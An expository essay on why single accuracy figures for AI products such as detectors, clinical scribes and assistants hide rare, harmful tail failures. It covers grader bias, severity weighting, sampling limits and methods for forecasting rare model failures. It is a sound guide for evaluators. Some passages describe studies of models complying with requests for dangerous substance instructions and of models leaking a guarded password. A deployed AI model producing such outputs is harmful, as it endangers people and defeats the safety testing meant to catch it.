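# What Aggregate Accuracy Claims for Deployed AI Products Hide About Tail Failures

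## What an accuracy figure is made of

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, says its AI-writing detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100 documents written entirely by people. Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that Australian Catholic University had wrongly accused students, including a paramedic student whose case rested on one detector report that marked 84 percent of an essay as AI-written.

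The two statements can both be true. If a university receives 100,000 honest essays, an error rate just under 1 percent would produce almost 1,000 false flags. Turnitin also warns instructors not to act on its score alone. The university told the ABC, the Australian broadcaster for which Bergin wrote, that it had dismissed about a quarter of all misconduct referrals and had immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents the ABC obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university dropped the tool in March 2025. It will not disclose how many students it wrongly accused, so outsiders cannot compare the published error rate with the rate in use.

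Companies often describe the AI products they sell with one number, such as "98 percent accurate". To calculate it, they divide the number of failures by the total number of cases (the *denominator*) and subtract the result from one. Someone must first decide which inputs to sample, what counts as one case, what counts as an error, who judges, what to do when the product declines to answer, and whether a grave error weighs more than a trivial one. The resulting figure applies to one version of the product over one period.

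An invented log shows how much these decisions matter. An AI assistant receives 1,000,000 queries on three kinds of topic:

| Topic | Queries | Share wrong | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 900,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 |
| Harder factual questions | 90,000 | 8% | 7,200 |
| Medicine doses | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1.37% | 13,700 |

Suppose also that each answer contains ten separate claims, that each wrong answer contains exactly one wrong claim, and that 2 percent of wrong answers lead the user to complain. The company could then publish any of five figures, all of them arithmetically correct:

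| Figure | Calculation | Question to which it is the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 98.63% | 986,300 right answers out of 1,000,000 | How often does a query get a right answer? |
| 90.5% | (99.5 + 92 + 80) ÷ 3 | How accurate is the product if the three topics matter equally? |
| 80% | 8,000 right answers out of 10,000 | How often is an answer about a dose right? |
| 99.86% | 9,986,300 right claims out of 10,000,000 | How often is a single claim right? |
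| 99.97% | 274 complaints in 1,000,000 queries | How often does a query pass without a complaint? |

### Which inputs, and how much each one counts

*Production traffic* is the set of inputs that real users send to a product in ordinary use. The 98.63 percent is a *query-weighted accuracy*, the share of correct outputs when each input counts as often as it occurs in that traffic. Routine requests make up nine tenths of the log, so they largely determine the result. If the assistant got every dose question wrong, its query-weighted accuracy would still be 97.83 percent.

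Each of the three topics is a *slice*, a subset of inputs that the company reports separately. A plain average over slices gives the 10,000 dose questions the same influence as the 900,000 routine requests, which lowers the accuracy figure from 98.63 to 90.5 percent. Neither weighting is neutral, because query weighting treats a topic as important in proportion to how often people ask about it, while the plain average depends on how someone drew the boundaries. Splitting the routine requests into five topics with the same error rate would raise the plain average to 95.6 percent.

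A company can also use a *selected test set* instead of its traffic. Someone picks the inputs because they are difficult, have caused failures before or are *adversarial inputs*, which a person writes to make the product fail. Scores on such a set help find weaknesses, but they cannot be read as failure rates in ordinary use unless one knows how often similar inputs occur there.

Turnitin tests each update on more than 700,000 academic papers written before the release of ChatGPT. The choice is sensible in that the papers are almost certain to be human work, but they differ from the essays students hand in today. The test differs even more from actual use at Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in a pilot program in Utah. The company claims that the system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time (Fortune, 2026). The study that persuaded its founders the system could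 handle renewals compared it with clinicians on urgent-care telehealth cases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The pilot covers renewals of 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, so its cases differ from those in the study and may well be easier.

### What counts as one case and what counts as an error

The *unit of count* is what counts as one case, such as a claim, an answer, a conversation or a user. In the log, counting claims instead of answers cuts the error rate to a tenth of what it was, though the outputs are the same. Counting users instead of answers would raise it, since one person sends many queries.

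Turnitin has published a false positive rate of under 1 percent for documents and around 4 percent for sentences. These rates have different denominators, so they don't show that the detector is four times worse at sentences. The document rate is the share of all fully human-written documents that the detector wrongly flags. *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, written by the company's chief product officer, Chechitelli, when the detector was new, explains the sentence rate as the chance that a *highlighted* sentence was written by a person. Its denominator is therefore only the highlighted sentences. Of the wrongly highlighted sentences, 54 percent are right next to AI writing, which suggests that many come from mixed documents, which the document rate doesn't cover.

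The rule for what counts as an error can change an accuracy figure just as much. In the Doctronic study, as Managed Healthcare Executive describes it, the system's diagnosis matched the clinician's in four out of five cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99 percent. Both figures can be true because different diagnoses may call for the same treatment. Both also measure agreement with a clinician, so when the system and the clinician make the same mistake, the case counts as a success.

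Turnitin's rule for counting false positives includes a threshold. The company states its false positive rate "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". Since a false positive is a document with no AI writing, this condition makes sense only if the 20 percent refers to the score the detector assigns. In that case, a human essay that scores 15 percent would not count as a false positive. The rate also leaves out AI text that the detector misses. Turnitin accepts some misses to keep false accusations low, and says that a document scored at 50 percent AI writing could contain as much as 65 percent.

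Without a common rule for what counts as an error, figures for the same task can differ widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI summaries of medical texts, says that published rates of hallucination (invented content) range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Some of that spread must come from differences in models and source texts, and some probably comes from differences in definitions.

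### Who decides

The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether an output is an error. For large samples it is now usually another language model, and its own mistakes pass into the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the effect with two quantities: *q*₁, the chance that the grader accepts a right answer, and *q*₀, the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If the true accuracy is *θ*, the grader will on average report

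*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

A grader that rejects 1 percent of right answers and accepts 30 percent of wrong ones would report 98.05 percent accuracy on the log, close to the true 98.63. But it would miss 4,110 of the 13,700 real errors and mark 9,863 right answers as wrong. If someone searched its list of errors for dangerous answers, more than half of what they read would be right answers. A grader that accepted 30 percent of wrong answers but rejected no right ones would report 99.04 percent.

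The total is easy to repair if one knows how often the grader errs. Solving the equation for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

which returns 98.63 percent here. In practice Lee and colleagues estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a smaller sample that people have also labeled, and widen the margin of error to allow for the size of that sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether their figure is raw or corrected, how large the human-labeled sample was and what kinds of chance variation the margin of error covers. The correction repairs the total only. It cannot identify which answers the grader got wrong.

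Human graders can also disagree about how serious an error is. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, had two clinicians rate 298 errors in transcripts of medical conversations as having no, minimal or significant clinical impact. The two agreed on 79 percent, and most of their disagreements were between no and minimal impact. They then met to resolve their differences, and the agreed ratings became the standard for the rest of the study.

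A company that counts complaints relies on its users to spot wrong answers, and users are poor at this, often because they cannot know that an answer is wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63 percent of them, and in 79 percent of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. A monitor that relied on open signs such as complaints or corrections would catch 12 percent of the failures. The invisible share is high partly because most of the conversations contain only one message from the user, who had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, it is still 50 percent. If 12 percent of the wrong answers in the invented log drew a complaint, instead of 2 percent, the complaint-based accuracy figure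 would be 99.84 percent, still well above the true one.

### Refusals, severity and dates

An *abstention* occurs when the product declines to answer. Suppose the assistant had declined half of the 10,000 dose questions and answered the other half with the same 20 percent error rate. Accuracy on doses would be 80 percent if the company excluded the refusals, 90 percent if it counted them as acceptable and 40 percent if it counted them as failures. Accuracy for the whole log would vary only between 98.23 and 98.73 percent. Turnitin's detector also abstains, showing no percentage for scores from 1 to 19 and not processing English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose.

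All the figures so far count each error once. A *severity weight* is a number that makes a grave error count for more than a trivial one, and leaving it out amounts to setting every weight to one. In speech recognition, the standard score is the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Ellis and colleagues give the example of software that transcribes "there is some extra bleeding" as "there isn't some extra bleeding". The error reverses the meaning but barely changes the score, because only one word is wrong. When they tuned a language model to grade transcripts, they penalized it most heavily for missing critical errors, which is in effect a severity weight.

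*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how background noise affects a clinical scribe, a system that transcribes a consultation and has a language model write it up. The system processed 272 recorded consultations with actors as patients, once clean and once with mild noise typical of offices, cafeterias and traffic. With noise, the word error rate rose from 16.54 to 17.25 percent, while the share of unsafe write-ups doubled from 13.6 to 27.2 percent. A language model graded safety against reference facts that physicians had checked, so the exact levels deserve some caution, but the doubling is harder to dismiss because the same grader scored both conditions. Few studies look for such effects. In a review of 30 medical summarization studies cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only one analyzed risks to patients.

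Figures also go out of date. Turnitin changed the architecture of its English detector in October 2026, so the early figure of 4 percent for sentences describes software no longer in use. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers above its search results, went from 85 to 91 percent correct on one test between October 2025 and February 2026, after a change of model. Google objects that the test is unlike real searches. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of their old prompts to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, though most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

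### Two senses of "tail"

The tail of a frequency graph is the thin end, where the rare cases are. In writing about AI, the word has two easily confused meanings, one about inputs and the other about outcomes. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "long tail" in the first sense, for information that seldom appears in training data, such as minor languages, specialized fields and poorly digitized history. It collects evidence that models do worse on rarer facts. In the second sense, the tail is the small share of errors that do a lot of damage, while most do little. A *tail failure* is one that is rare in production traffic, unusually harmful, or both.

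Rare inputs and harmful errors sometimes coincide, but each can occur without the other. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open-source models failed to identify about 60 percent of rare diseases even when given the relevant symptoms. They also cite a test in which models ranked little-known holidays badly, where the inputs are just as obscure but the errors do little harm. Common inputs can also lead to harmful errors, as when the scribe in the study by Jiang and colleagues produced unsafe notes from ordinary consultations with ordinary background noise.

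The wrong doses in the invented log are both rare and dangerous. Their *prevalence*, meaning how often a failure occurs in production traffic, is 200 per 100,000 queries. But the routine requests produce 4,500 errors, and if half of those were grave (a wrong emergency number, say), they would outnumber the wrong doses. A tester who searched only among unusual questions would miss these grave routine errors.

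### What an average is good for

The average is still a reasonable statistic. Someone who asks the assistant only routine questions will get a right answer 99.5 percent of the time, so 98.63 percent is a fair, if slightly low, estimate for them. Where errors do little harm and are much alike, as in suggesting film titles, the average may be nearly all anyone needs.

An accuracy figure is also useful for comparing versions. If a company runs two versions on the same inputs, with the same unit and definition of an error, most of the arbitrary choices affect both scores equally, so the difference between them is informative. The grader is a partial exception, because it may be more lenient toward one version's style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

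Average accuracy can rise while a product gets worse for some users. Imagine an update that halves the error rate on routine requests, to 0.25 percent, and doubles it on dose requests, to 40 percent. Total wrong answers fall from 13,700 to 13,450, so the average improves, but the number of people who receive a wrong dose rises from 2,000 to 4,000. The engineers would need to see the error rate on dose requests alongside the average to notice this.

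## What probability theory says about averages and rare failures

Query-weighted accuracy is a weighted sum over slices. If slice *k* has a share *w*ₖ of production traffic and the product gets a share *a*ₖ of it right, overall accuracy is

*A* = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ,

where Σ means adding up over all slices. For the invented query log this gives 0.90 × 99.5 + 0.09 × 92 + 0.01 × 80 = 98.63 percent.

No slice can lower aggregate accuracy by more than its share of traffic, so a slice with 1 percent of the traffic can fail every time and lower it by only one percentage point. Since the errors in one slice cannot outnumber all errors, a slice's error rate is at most (1 − *A*) ÷ *w*ₖ. If a product's published accuracy is 98.63 percent, a topic with a tenth of the traffic must be at least 86.3 percent accurate, but a topic with less than 1.37 percent of the traffic could be wrong every time.

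There is also reason to expect worse results on small slices than on large ones. Badhe and colleagues trace part of language models' weakness on rare facts to training. The average adjustment a model receives for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears in the training text, and adjustments for common patterns often overwrite the few made for rare ones. A topic that is rare in the training text isn't necessarily rare in traffic, but obscure topics are probably often rare in both.

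### Slices that nobody has labeled

To use the formula, someone must know what the slices are, and sometimes nobody does. A category such as "lung cancer" can contain several distinct kinds of case, and the model can do badly on one that the labels do not separate. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this *hidden stratification*.

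A well-known example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewing the missed cases noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors usually use to treat a collapsed lung, and then labeled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80 percent of the collapsed lungs had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected those cases. The model did worst on the patients for whom detection mattered most, because patients with drains were already being treated and an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

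Another model found 98.1 percent of 643 hip fractures but only 90 percent of the 38 subtle ones. Poor performance on a subgroup is not always dangerous. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the lower AUC unlikely to matter clinically because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

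They tried three ways of finding such slices. Experts can list and label the subtypes in advance, but they will miss any they do not think of. A reviewer can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a subtype that appears only a few times. Software can group similar images and compare error rates between groups. This worked for the drains, which appeared in 17 percent of images in the high-error group and 84 percent in the low-error group, but it didn't usefully separate the bone and joint X-rays.

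*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match recorded patient and scan details. Automatic grouping is also limited, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), because it usually relies on the model's own internal representation of the images, and training pushes a model to ignore the incidental differences that may be causing the errors. A company that reports accuracy by age, sex and language may therefore still miss its worst slice.

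### When the better model is worse

Buyers and developers also use averages to choose between models. Models that score higher on data from one source usually score higher on data from another, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, checked whether this pattern holds within subsets of the new data. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an algorithm to search the new data for examples on which models that scored higher on the original data did worse. They then confirmed the reversal on models the search had not used. Some of the subsets they found made up more than half of the new data.

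Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, put the result more strongly in an interview with Jarvis (2026) in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The study measured a negative correlation across many models, meaning that on these subsets, models with higher accuracy in the first setting tend to have lower accuracy in the second. The best model in the first setting is therefore not necessarily the worst in the second.

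The subsets are not simply hard examples, because the correlation was near zero rather than negative when the researchers selected the images that models most often got wrong. In the chest X-ray data, a subset of 5,000 images differed from the rest in patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. But an algorithm picked the subsets to produce a reversal, so they need not match any group a doctor would recognize, and attempts to describe them in words gave inconsistent results. The reversal also did not appear in vision-language models used without further training, where correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against reading this as robustness, since both sets of data may have been new to those models, or both familiar. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the usual positive pattern is "often" a product of pooling unlike examples,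 but in the published abstract they wrote only that it can be.

### Weighing errors by harm

To include severity, multiply each slice's share of traffic by its error rate *e*ₖ and by a severity weight *s*ₖ. Expected harm per query is then

*H* = Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ*s*ₖ.

Suppose that an error on a routine request has a weight of 1, an error on a harder factual question 2 and a wrong dose 50. The log then looks like this:

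| Topic | Share of queries | Share of errors | Severity weight | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 90% | 32.8% | 1 | 3.8% |
| Harder factual questions | 9% | 52.6% | 2 | 12.1% |
| Medicine doses | 1% | 14.6% | 50 | 84.1% |

The weight of 50 is a judgment, and the result depends on it. With a weight of 10, dose questions would account for 51 percent of the harm, and with a weight of 5 they would account for less than the harder factual questions.

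Multiplying the average error rate by the average severity understates the total harm in this log. The average severity, weighted by traffic, is 1.58, so 13,700 errors would come to about 21,600 units of harm, but the correct total is 118,900. The estimate is too low because the product's error rate is highest on the queries where errors are most severe. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expect this combination in medicine, since serious diseases are generally rarer than mild ones and models tend to do worse on rare types of cases.

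The hypothetical update that halved the error rate on routine requests and doubled it on doses would raise accuracy from 98.63 to 98.66 percent, but it would also raise expected harm by 82 percent.

### Repeated use

An accuracy figure for single queries understates how likely a regular user is to see an error. If each query has a 98.63 percent chance of a right answer and the queries are independent, a user who makes ten queries has a 12.9 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.9863¹⁰). Over 100 queries, the chance is about 75 percent.

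Independence is a strong assumption, because people return to the same topics and a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Clustering of this kind leaves the average number of errors unchanged, at 0.137 per ten queries, but changes who gets them:

| Assumption about a user's ten queries | Users with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Each is a random draw from all traffic | 12.9% |
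| All are on one topic, with independent errors | 10.4% |
| All are right or all are wrong | 1.37% |

Clustering concentrates the errors on fewer users. In the second row, the chance of at least one error is 4.9 percent for someone who asks only routine questions and 89 percent for someone who asks only about doses. The company's average describes neither person, and a patient who manages several medicines is much closer to the second.

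### How much testing a low rate needs

A system can pass every test case and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a test of *n* cases with no failures gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 3 ÷ *n* on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

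Drug researchers routinely use this rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had a liver problem, the researchers could have been 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but adds that reviewers should first ask how thoroughly a study's researchers looked for harm. If the people checking an AI product's answers cannot recognize a wrong dose, finding no errors is weak evidence that errors are rare, however many answers they check.

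Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries of patient records to hospitals, advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than 1 per 100,000. Supporting that claim would take about 300,000 checked cases with no failures, or about 474,000 with one. A sample of 1,000 cases is a respectable size for a human review, but finding no failures in it would only rule out rates above 300 per 100,000.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 dose answers contain a grave error, a tester would need 300,000 dose answers without one. Since doses make up 1 percent of the log, a random sample of all traffic would have to contain 30 million queries. Sampling dose questions directly requires far fewer queries, but is only possible for a subgroup that someone has already identified.

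The cases must also be independent. Ten answers from one conversation may share a misunderstanding, so 300,000 answers from 30,000 conversations carry less information than 300,000 answers from separate conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, handles the same problem by resampling whole papers to calculate margins of error.

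Weighted sampling can reduce the number of items that need labeling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A model gives each item a risk score, and the system samples high-scoring and widely seen items more often. It then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so the method can still find violations that the risk model missed. But a violation among the low-scoring items carries a large weight, and a few of these can make the estimate unstable.

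### False alarms when failures are rare

The person or program that checks sampled answers can be accurate enough to measure overall accuracy but useless for measuring a rare failure. Suppose that 10 answers in 100,000 contain a grave error and that the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Even if it catches all 10, it will also flag about 1,000 answers that have no grave error, so the measured rate of grave errors will be about 100 times the true rate.

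When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms distort the count far more than its misses do. A grader that missed half of the ten failures would lower the count by 5, while its false alarms would raise it by 1,000. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all detections false. At Pinterest they therefore tune the grader mainly to avoid false alarms, and they treat a sudden rise in measured violations as suspect until someone has investigated it.

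*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented references in scientific papers, gives a more extreme case. If 2 percent of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 references GPT-5.1 flags are real. Rarity is only part of the reason. Judging from the benchmark's figures, GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag an invented reference as a real one, so it is a weak detector however common invented references are. When 1 to 2 percent of references are invented, even the best tool in the benchmark raises four or five false alarms for each invented reference it catches.

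The correction for grader error that Lee and colleagues recommend also works here in principle. Subtracting the expected false alarms from the 1,010 flags leaves the ten real failures. But the false-alarm rate has to be estimated from a sample that people have checked. If they check 1,000 good answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten, the margin of error on the false-alarm rate is about ±0.6 percentage points, or ±600 per 100,000, while the real failure rate is only 10 per 100,000. To narrow the margin to ±5 per 100,000, people would have to check about 15 million good answers. They could get the same precision without the grader by checking about 154,000 randomly chosen answers.

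This limit affected the study of AI reviewers. Its classifier labeled pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar, and in a human-labeled sample it wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. Because of this error rate, the correction set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier labeled fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs as similar, whatever the true share. When a failure is rare, the correction can break down even with a good grader, whereas in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* it becomes unstable because the grader can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

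A more practical approach is to use the grader as a filter and have people read everything it flags. In the example, they would read 1,010 answers instead of 100,000 and discard the false alarms. They would still miss any failure the grader did not flag, so their count of failures would be a minimum unless they also checked enough of the remaining answers to estimate the misses.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

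Some failures are too rare for any practical test to find reliably. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. Testers who tried a million prompts would probably not find such a prompt, but users who sent ten billion would send about a hundred of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They start from the fact that language models choose their words partly at random. A query that produced a harmless answer in a test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one, and this chance contains information that a simple pass or fail does not. Their method has five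 steps:

1. Collect test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the expected traffic.
2. Estimate each query's chance *p* of producing the failure, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
3. Convert each chance to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, which is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
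5. Fit a straight line through the ten points, extend it to the size of the deployment and convert the result back to a chance.

Suppose the line gives the riskiest query in 100 a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure (10⁻⁴) and the riskiest in 1,000 a 1 in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, from −4 to −3, then to −2.25 at 10,000 queries and −1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would therefore fail about 2 percent of the time, roughly twenty times as often as the riskiest query in the test.

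A developer may also want to know the chance of at least one failure anywhere in the deployment. This is the repeated-use calculation with a separate failure probability for each query, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is very risky.

They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders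 of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind these forecasts. The first is that the highest scores continue along a straight line beyond the test. The forecast will be too low if they curve upward and too high if they flatten out. The second is that the test contains the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in deployment. Some kinds of input may be common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. The line then describes only the other inputs, and the forecast can be far too low because of the same hidden stratification that affects averages.

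The forecasts failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had not tested deployment queries that differ in kind from test queries, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage, as developers do in deployment simulation. This should help with kinds of input that users already send, but not with new ones or those too rare to appear in the sample.

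Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest scores fall closer to the line. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming riskier. When they trained without a safeguard against this, forecasts improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent.

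Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a rare failure occurs by making it common, measuring it and then calculating back to the rate in normal use. In their main example, they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures either before or after the fine-tuning. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.15 percent for both versions, so the runs can't show whether the training helped.

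They therefore reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to the model's word probabilities and kept going past the original model until failures became frequent. In one batch of 1,024 runs, 124 failed. They then calculated how quickly the failure rate would fall on the way back to the fine-tuned model, based on how the probability of each failed output changed with the strength of the reversal. Of 41 failure rates estimated this way, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates they had measured directly. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labeled runs, while measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands.

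An outside auditor could not use this method on most commercial products, because it requires the model's full word probabilities both before and after fine-tuning. It also cannot reveal a dangerous kind of query that nobody thought to test, since it estimates how often a known failure occurs on prompts the tester has chosen.

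## Studies that grade errors by severity

Calculating expected harm requires judging how bad each error is. Translators and their clients have had a detailed scheme for this since 2014, and researchers and companies now grade language model errors in similar ways.

### A scoring scheme from translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for scoring a translation by listing its errors. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) explains that an evaluator marks each error in a sample of text and assigns it a type and a severity. The types fall into seven groups, including accuracy (such as mistranslations or omissions), fluency (such as grammar mistakes), terminology and style. There are usually four severities. A neutral issue is only a preference, a minor error is noticeable but does not mislead, a major error may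 mislead the reader, and a critical error makes the text unfit for use.

Each severity has a multiplier. The defaults are 0, 1, 5 and 25, according to the training guide *Preliminary Stage*. Users can also give some types of error more weight than others. A companion guide, *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), works through a translation with ten minor errors and two major ones of a type that counts double:

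(10 × 1 × 1) + (2 × 5 × 2) = 30 penalty points.

The evaluator then adjusts for length. One common formula, which *LQM* (2026) uses in a recent variant of the framework, is

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ words).

If the sample had 1,000 words, the translation would score 97. It would score 98.8 if every error counted once, regardless of severity. The two major errors make up a sixth of the errors but two thirds of the weighted penalty.

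In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply MQM to more than 100,000 segments of translated news, mostly single sentences. The translators ranked human translations above machine translations in both language pairs, whereas two of the human translations had come last in earlier ratings from the annual machine translation conference. The severity weights probably explain little of this change, because professionals who gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6 ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

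Trained annotators often disagree about individual errors. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) found that its annotators' agreement on segments ranged from 0.26 to 0.54 across four translation directions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the strictest of six Chinese–English raters gave 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, although all six had similar workloads.

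Lommel and colleagues, several of whom help maintain the framework, argue that such disagreement comes from the ambiguity of language, not from poor raters. They recommend samples of more than 200 sentences, where trained raters tend to agree more. A larger sample makes an average score more stable, but it helps less with tail failures. If a sample contains only three critical errors, a disagreement about one of them changes the count by a third.

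Freitag and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping the critical class. They considered the line between major and critical errors too subjective for general translation, since it depends on how someone will use the text. Under their version of MQM, a misleading sentence in a news story can therefore get the same severity as an error that could injure someone.

### Few errors, many of them harmful

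In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written consultation notes. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47 percent of the sentences and classed 44 percent of those inventions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That is about one major invention per 155 sentences. If such errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have roughly an 18 percent chance of containing at least one.

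Omissions were more common than inventions, at 3.45 percent of the sentences in the consultation transcripts, but clinicians classed only about 17 percent of the omissions as major. Combining inventions and omissions into one error rate would hide this difference.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1 percent of transcripts from OpenAI's speech transcription software, Whisper, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38 percent of these invented passages were explicitly harmful, for instance because they added violence or a false claim of authority. The figures describe a 2023 version of the software. The later experiment with background noise by Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap between error rates and harm.

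### Equal accuracy, different errors

Severity grades are most useful for choosing between products if products with the same error rate differ in how bad their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) looked for such differences among 21 language models with downloadable weights. The study did not include the largest proprietary models or models trained for long reasoning.

Wang had a language model write 10,000 factual questions, 1,250 in each of eight fields such as biology, law and finance. Some are trap questions meant to elicit invented answers. The models tested got between 50 and 66 percent of the full set wrong, but these error rates don't apply to ordinary use because the test set was selected.

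Each answer received a severity score from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A score of 1 means a detail is wrong but the answer is essentially right. A 2 means the answer contains a substantive mistake, such as the wrong year for a major event, and a 3 means the central claim is wrong. A 4 means the answer is largely invented, such as a description of a court case that never happened.

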